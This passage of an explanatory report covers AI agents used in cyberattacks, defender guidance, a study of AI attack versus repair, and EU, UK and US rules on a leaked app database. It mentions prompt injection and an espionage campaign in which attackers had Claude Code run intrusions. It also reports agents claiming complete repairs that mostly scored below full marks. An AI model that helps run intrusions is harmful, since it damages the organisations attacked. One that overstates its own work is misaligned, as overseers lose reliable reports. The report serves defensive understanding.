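| Deleting backups before demanding a ransom | Backups that a stolen administrator account can't delete | The victim can restore its files | Threats to publish stolen data |

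Either of the first two measures would probably have kept the FortiGate attacker out, because the attacker guessed passwords on login pages open to the internet.

CISA recommends second factors that resist phishing. A fake login page can collect a six-digit code and pass it to the real site within seconds. A passkey or hardware key works only with the real site's address, so the fake page can't collect anything usable. But these factors don't stop an attacker who has stolen a login token, because the token comes from a session that has already passed the check. Programs that use API keys usually have no second factor.

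Patching matters more when AI agents write the exploits. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that Google found an attack framework that exploited, without human input, flaws that already had patches. The patches protected only the organisations that had installed them.

CISA advises separating networks by giving each public-facing device access only to the internal systems it needs. An attacker with a stolen firewall password can then reach much less of the network. Backup servers also need protection because the FortiGate attacker targeted them, though CISA's list of actions doesn't include backups.

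### What basic protection does to an attacker's costs

Some criminals left their Cairn installations open to the internet, and the consultancy NorForge read what they had typed. Sanabria (2026) reports in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* that requests as crude as "fetch credit cards" sometimes worked. This is better evidence that people with almost no hacking skill can use these frameworks than most of the autumn attacks provide, although NorForge could study only criminals who had left their installations exposed.

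The criminals spent $4.17 per target and about $50 per success, which implies that roughly one attack in 12 succeeded. If basic protections cut that to one in 100, each success would cost $417. Some victims would still be worth attacking at that price, but many small ones would not.

Small organisations used to benefit from a shortage of attackers. Sanabria recalls that the criminals who broke into Uber in 2016 had more than 100,000 working credentials but used only two sets before they were arrested. AI agents can work through a list of that size with little effort.

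A more professional group also had a low confirmed success rate. A China-linked group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, and investigators confirmed further activity at nine of them, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). Investigators may have missed others.

### When an intrusion takes hours

In *M-Trends 2026* (2026), Mandiant, Google's incident investigation team, did not count 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. On October 30, 2026, Google and Mandiant published guidance on repairing and strengthening networks against attack frameworks. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) presents these "machine-speed intrusions" as a new paradigm. CISA recommended it to defenders a month later.

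But some intruders were already fast before ARTEX existed. The FBI's *COUNTERSHIFT 01*, a guide for defenders, cites one security firm's figure that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached. In another firm's cases, the fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft in 72 minutes.

Florian Roth, a security researcher quoted in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026), says an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a system offline still takes an hour. An on-call engineer may need time to read the alert, work out what is happening and find a manager who can approve a shutdown.

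Defenders do have one advantage. The frameworks' agents try many routes at once, and each failed login or scan can leave a record. CISA advises defenders to look for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. It also recommends sending logs to a separate, protected system, where an intruder can't easily erase them.

The noise helps only if the organisation is monitoring the machines under attack, and ARTEX's agents have looked for machines without security software. The NCSC also warns that future frameworks may prioritise stealth.

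### Which responses should be automatic

The FBI advises organisations to decide in advance which protections run automatically, who can act without waiting for approval, and which decisions stay with the person responsible for a service. Steps that could be automated include cancelling stolen credentials and isolating affected machines.

If p is the chance that an alarm is real, an automatic response is worthwhile when:

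p × damage prevented > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a fast response prevents $10,000 of damage at the clinic. Ending a suspicious login session costs about $1 if the alarm is false, because someone has to log in again. That is worth doing even if only one alarm in 5,000 is real. Taking the booking page offline costs $5,000 in lost appointments, so it's worth doing only if more than a third of alarms are real. (These figures are invented.)

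Responses that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse should be automatic. A named person should usually decide whether to shut down a whole service, partly because an attacker who learns what triggers an automatic shutdown could set it off on purpose. The FBI suggests testing two protections on one important service, then repeating an everyday task, such as paying a bill, to check the service still works.

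### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

AI can help defenders strengthen systems before an attack, detect and investigate intrusions, and automate the response, according to AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*. Futurescot describes the NCSC's vision of "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that contain attacks in real time.

David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, he cites the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. For example, a defender's agent needs permission to touch a server, and somebody is accountable for any outage it causes, while an attacker's agent can crash the server and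 move on.

Developers have been working on automatic repair of software flaws for some time. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest called the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025. Teams built systems to find and patch flaws without human help. But much of the published testing of automatic repair uses known flaws, and a model may have seen the fixes in training.

In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested seven combinations of model and agent software in five software environments whose flaws had no published solution. Some were real flaws that the researchers had reported privately and nobody had patched yet. Each combination had up to three hours per task to write either an attack or a repair. Grading programs scored each attempt from 0 to 1, and a repair also had to keep the software working. The researchers separately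 tested three systems on 209 published memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory it shouldn't.

| Test | Attack | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five unpublished environments, average score | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| 209 published flaws, GPT-5.5 | 96% succeeded | 85% succeeded |
| 209 published flaws, Claude Opus 4.7 | 80% | 57% |
| 209 published flaws, GPT-5.3-Codex | 77% | 84% |

Results varied widely around the averages. Repair scored higher than attack in two of the unpublished environments and lower in three. In two of those three, every repair scored zero. Repair did better in a further set of cryptographic tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex's lead in repair could be due to chance. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 40 more attacks than that model but only three more repairs.

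The two tasks have different standards for success, so a higher attack score doesn't mean that attacking is easier by the same amount. Safeguards may also have lowered some attack scores. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trains to refuse most requests to break into systems, averaged only 0.13 on attack.

Heldt and colleagues then tested whether repairs held up. After a defending agent had stopped the original attack, at least one other attack still worked in 92 of 524 test intervals (18%). In a sequence of contests where the attacker could read the defender's changes, the attacker won 115 of 117 rounds (98%). Attackers did not necessarily bypass that share of repairs, because a round also counted as an attacker win if the repair broke the software, some repairs were only half finished when tested, and the rounds were not independent. Still, the results show that blocking one known attack is a poor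 test of a repair.

The agents also judged their own work unreliably. In the unpublished environments, agents claimed a complete repair in 12 records, and 9 of those repairs earned less than full marks.

### From a finished repair to an installed one

A repair protects nobody until people install it. The delay matters more as AI gets faster at turning a published patch into an attack:

days exposed after a patch = days until users install it − days until attackers can exploit the flaw

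Suppose a company takes 30 days to install a patch and attackers need 14 to build an exploit. The company is exposed for 16 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure rises to 29 days. Writing the patch faster helps against attackers who already know about the flaw, but it does not shorten this later period.

Large organisations may delay an update to test whether it breaks other software, or because the system can't stop during working hours. The FBI guide cites research that found attackers begin scanning for a flaw within 15 minutes of its announcement. Few organisations could install a patch that quickly by hand, so the practical defence is to update automatically where possible and keep other systems off the internet.

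AI tools that help defenders find flaws also add to the work of fixing them. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovers many old flaws in quick succession, The Record reports. Project Glasswing has already found flaws faster than maintainers can fix them. On October 21, European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find long-hidden flaws in PHP, a programming language used for websites, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026).

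### Incident-response firms are turning victims away

After a breach, many companies hire specialists to remove the intruder and restore their systems. In a Reuters survey of 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms, carried by Claims Journal, most reported sharp increases in breaches in October 2026. Many put the rise at 30% to 100%. On October 29 alone, the Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June.

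The firms measured different things, including calls, confirmed incidents and critical cases, and they benefit from reporting high demand. Not all of them saw a surge. Sophos and Huntress said their incident counts were flat compared with a year earlier, although Sophos billed 23% more hours. Rapid7's count rose 41%, but its number of severe incidents stayed level. Rapid7's pattern would fit a rise in crude attacks made possible by AI, but the survey can't show how much of the increase AI caused.

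A shortage of responders also makes each successful attack more harmful, because the intruder has more time to work. Criminals also had trouble keeping up. Sygnia's chief executive said that when one US company tried to pay a ransom, the gang replied that it was too busy and asked the company to wait.

### Why small organisations gain least

A bank can give a defensive AI agent its source code, test the proposed repairs and have staff ready to install them. A small clinic has nobody to do this, and may have nobody to read an alert on a Saturday night. It is also unlikely to have a contract with an incident-response firm, so after an attack it would be seeking help at the same time as other victims without contracts.

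The clinic is safest where somebody else maintains the software. Its mail provider patches the mail servers without the owner doing anything, which may leave the clinic better protected than a medium-sized company that runs its own. But relying on suppliers means that one break-in can threaten many customers, as at ConnectWise. (The FBI guide describes what appears to be the same attack, but says only that the attackers tried to sign in to the customers' environments.)

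The home-built booking page gets less of this help. Its access rules exist only in that one app, so no software company will find and patch the mistake in them. A mistake like this was once fairly safe because few attackers would bother to study one clinic's website. Roth argues that agents have removed that protection, since they can examine custom apps, old interfaces and even archived versions of a site with little effort.

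He recommends "defensive minimalism", which means removing anything attackers could reach that people don't need for their work. The clinic owner can do some of this without technical knowledge, by deleting test versions of the app and disconnecting unused accounts. The owner can also choose not to collect the reason for each visit, so that a stranger who gets past the access rules can't steal it.

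## Standards and laws

The law may also require the owner to leave out the reason for each visit. If the clinic is in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires the owner to collect only the personal data the clinic needs. The GDPR applies to almost any business, with or without technical staff. Newer standards and laws on AI security mostly address companies that train models or employ people to secure them.

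### Guides for developers and security teams

OWASP, the non-profit that tracks weaknesses in web applications, publishes one list of ten risks for language-model applications and another for agents. Prompt injection is first on the 2025 language-model list, which also includes "excessive agency", meaning more tools, permissions or independence than a task needs. The agent list, from December 2025, starts with attackers redirecting an agent's goals and also covers poisoned memories, malicious add-ons and users who trust an agent too much. OWASP relies heavily on expert judgement, so a high place on a list doesn't show that an attack is common.

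The US standards agency NIST has been extending its general security controls to AI. In August 2025 it proposed separate sets of controls for single agents, teams of agents and AI developers, among others. In January 2026 it asked the public how to secure agents, and in February it launched a standards initiative for them. Part of this work concerns how an agent proves its identity and on whose authority it acts. For example, a service that can distinguish a mail assistant from its owner can give the assistant fewer permissions. NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, and following it generally takes security staff.

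### MITRE's catalogues and the missing entries

MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue covers attacks on computer networks, while its ATLAS catalogue covers attacks on AI systems. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with 16 companies, with agents as a major focus, helped add or update more than 45 ATLAS techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. ATLAS now has monthly updates and a filter that separates established threats from emerging ones.

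In June 2026, Guru and colleagues argued that ATT&CK had no entry for an AI agent choosing the next step or running a whole intrusion by itself, although they could match all 13,873 malicious actions in their data to existing entries. Their main example is GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, but the attackers got the maximum risk score of 100 because Claude Code ran the tools, interpreted the results and decided what to do next.

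Guru and colleagues had used version 18 of ATT&CK, which MITRE had already replaced. Version 19 came out on April 28, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which MITRE runs, describes an entry for attackers who query public AI services. Version 20 followed on October 13, and Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* shows that its new entries include direct and indirect prompt injection. MITRE also added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems to its record of campaigns.

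But Guru and colleagues wanted labels for what an attacker's own agent does, whereas prompt injection is an attack on someone else's agent. They proposed new categories that span the existing ones, and said Anthropic was discussing changes with MITRE. MITRE's summary of version 20 doesn't mention any such categories.

The lack of a common label for autonomous attacks probably matters more for measuring the threat than for stopping it. A second login factor blocks a login with a stolen password whether a person or an agent attempts it. But nobody can easily add up different companies' reports to find out how common autonomous attacks are. Even with a label, a victim wouldn't know whether a person or an agent was making the decisions. Anthropic could see how the GTG-1002 attackers directed Claude, but the attackers' targets could see only the resulting activity.

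### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act and AI Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for manufacturers of connected devices and software. Most apply from December 11, 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), but since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem, a full notification within 72 hours and, for an exploited flaw, a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the reporting duty also covers older products, including ones the manufacturer no longer supports.

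Whether the EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers an app depends largely on where the app runs. Under the Commission's July guidance, which Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* summarises, the act covers an app that people install on a phone but not one that they use only in a browser, unless the browser app supports the functions of a covered product. The makers of two apps with the same unprotected database could therefore have different legal duties. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means, as cyberresilienceact.eu points out.

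The AI Act regulates AI models and systems, so few of its rules apply to an ordinary app written by AI. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Developers of the most capable models must test them against attacks and protect them from theft.

The act also requires high-risk AI systems to resist attacks such as poisoning and evasion. Those rules were due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Neither a general mail assistant nor an app builder would normally count as high-risk, so the delay makes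 little difference to most non-specialists.

### British and American rules

The UK government published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover AI systems from design to disposal and set out tasks for developers, operators and the people who control the data. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification that April and later into a European Standard, EN 304 223. Under the code, organisations should give users clear guidance, but the users themselves have no assigned tasks.

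In the US, older laws cover most ordinary break-ins and leaks. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorised access a crime, and it could presumably also apply to an attacker who directs an AI agent to break in. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies with unreasonably poor data security, and every state requires businesses to tell people about certain breaches.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This definition excludes much smaller incidents, such as a leaked customer list. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. That month, President Trump ordered the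 Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

| Instrument | Model developer | Company deploying an agent | App-building platform | Person who typed the request | Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OWASP's lists | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Voluntary |
| NIST's agent work | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Voluntary |
| MITRE's catalogues | Partly | Its security team | Its security team | No | Voluntary |
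| UK code and EN 304 223 | Yes | Yes, as operator | Yes, for its AI system | No | Voluntary |
| Cyber Resilience Act | If it sells covered software | If it sells covered software | For software its customers install | If they market an installed app | Reporting since September 2026, most other duties from December 2027 |
| AI Act | Yes | Yes, mainly for high-risk uses | Yes, but with few duties | Rarely | In stages until August 2028 |
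| GDPR | When it handles personal data | Yes | Usually as the owner's supplier | Yes, unless the use is purely personal | Binding since 2018 |
| California's act | The most powerful models only | No | No | No | Took effect January 2026 |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | If it breaks in | If it breaks in | If it breaks in | If they break in | Binding |

The technical guides explain what secure software needs, but they don't help a non-specialist who asks an AI to write software. The GDPR does bind that person, but it requires "appropriate" security without explaining how to write an access rule.

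### A shop's customer records leak

Suppose a shop owner in France uses an app builder to make an app where customers can see their orders, and publishes it under the shop's name. The database has no row-level rule restricting each customer to their own records. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the owner learns that a thief has downloaded every customer's name, address and purchases.

| Who may owe something | To whom | What |
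| --- | --- | --- |
| Shop owner | Customers | Appropriate security, a warning if the leak puts them at high risk, and compensation for damage |
| Shop owner | Data protection authority | A report by 9 a.m. on Thursday, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk |
| Shop owner, if customers install the app | National computer security team | An early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a full notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday |
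| App builder | Shop owner | Prompt notice if it discovers the leak, and whatever the contract promises |
| App builder | Customers | Secure hosting, and compensation if it broke its own duties |
| Model developer | App builder | Technical information about the model, under the AI Act |

Under the GDPR, the owner is the "controller" because they decided what data to collect and why. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, after a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, that a leak alone doesn't prove poor security. But the controller has to show the security was appropriate, which would be difficult for someone who can't read the access rules. The court also held that a person's fear of misuse can count as damage, so customers might have a claim even if nobody has used their data yet.

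The app builder hosts the records for the owner, which normally makes it a "processor" with security duties. It's unclear whether those duties extend to an access rule that its agent should have written. The builder could argue that the rule belongs to the app, which the owner controls. The owner could reply that the agent made every technical decision. Under the GDPR, a processor is supposed to follow the controller's instructions, but this owner gave none about access. If both are responsible, a customer can claim the full amount from either one, and whoever pays can recover a share from the other.

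According to Addleshaw Goddard, under the Cyber Resilience Act somebody who assembles components into a new product and markets it under their own name is the manufacturer of the whole product. That could describe the shop owner, even though the builder's agent did the assembling. The hosted database counts as part of an installed app if the app needs the database to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer designed the database or took responsibility for its design. A court would have to decide whether typing a short description meets the design condition.

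A warning from a friendly researcher wouldn't by itself count as active exploitation, because the act requires evidence of a malicious attacker. Under the act, small and very small businesses can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they still have to report.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive probably won't help these customers much. It covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and claimants don't have to prove negligence. But it compensates people for destroyed or corrupted data, and a thief who copies a customer list doesn't destroy or corrupt it.

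### Who should bear the responsibility

EU law puts much of the responsibility on the shop owner, who is poorly placed to prevent the leak. Some people would shift more of it to platforms and model developers, because they can fix a mistake for everyone. The app-building companies took the opposite position in their replies to RedAccess.

An estimate of costs favours the platforms doing the checking. Take the earlier example of 100,000 new apps a day, of which 1,000 hold real people's data and 100 of those expose it. If a platform spends 10 cents testing every app and catches half of the exposed ones, it pays $10,000 to prevent 50 exposures, or $200 each. If the makers of the 1,000 apps each pay an engineer $50, they spend $50,000. Even if the engineers catch every flaw, that is $500 per exposure prevented. (Apart from Lovable's 100,000 apps and the $50 review, these figures are invented.)

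The main objection is that rules for large platforms also burden small ones. A $50,000 compliance bill, another invented figure, would cost a platform with 8 million users less than a cent per user. A start-up with 200 users would pay $250 per user and might close, leaving the large platforms with less competition.

Rules can also discourage the security fixes they are meant to encourage. The Cyber Resilience Act treats a substantially modified product as a new one. A security update can count as a substantial modification if, for example, it changes how data flows in a way that creates a risk the original assessment didn't foresee. A small company might delay such an update to avoid the paperwork. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, raised concerns about such burdens, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation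 guidance* reports that the final guidance makes them less likely for routine fixes.

Volunteers who publish free code have the strongest case for an exemption, because they earn nothing from it and can't know which apps will use it. The act already treats them more leniently. Organisations that support open-source projects don't have to report until December 11, 2027, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the act exempts them from fines. Companies that find a flaw in an open-source component must normally tell its maintainer, but not if they can confirm that the maintainer already knows. This exception should spare maintainers some duplicate reports.

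These objections are much weaker against a narrow duty on companies that charge people for generating and hosting apps. The duty could be to test the access rules of any app that stores personal data and tell its maker in plain words who can read that data. Volunteers would have no new duties, and the cost per app would be small even for a start-up, since software can run the test. The company would still need the maker to say which records are private. The maker could reasonably remain responsible for answering honestly and for deciding what data to collect.
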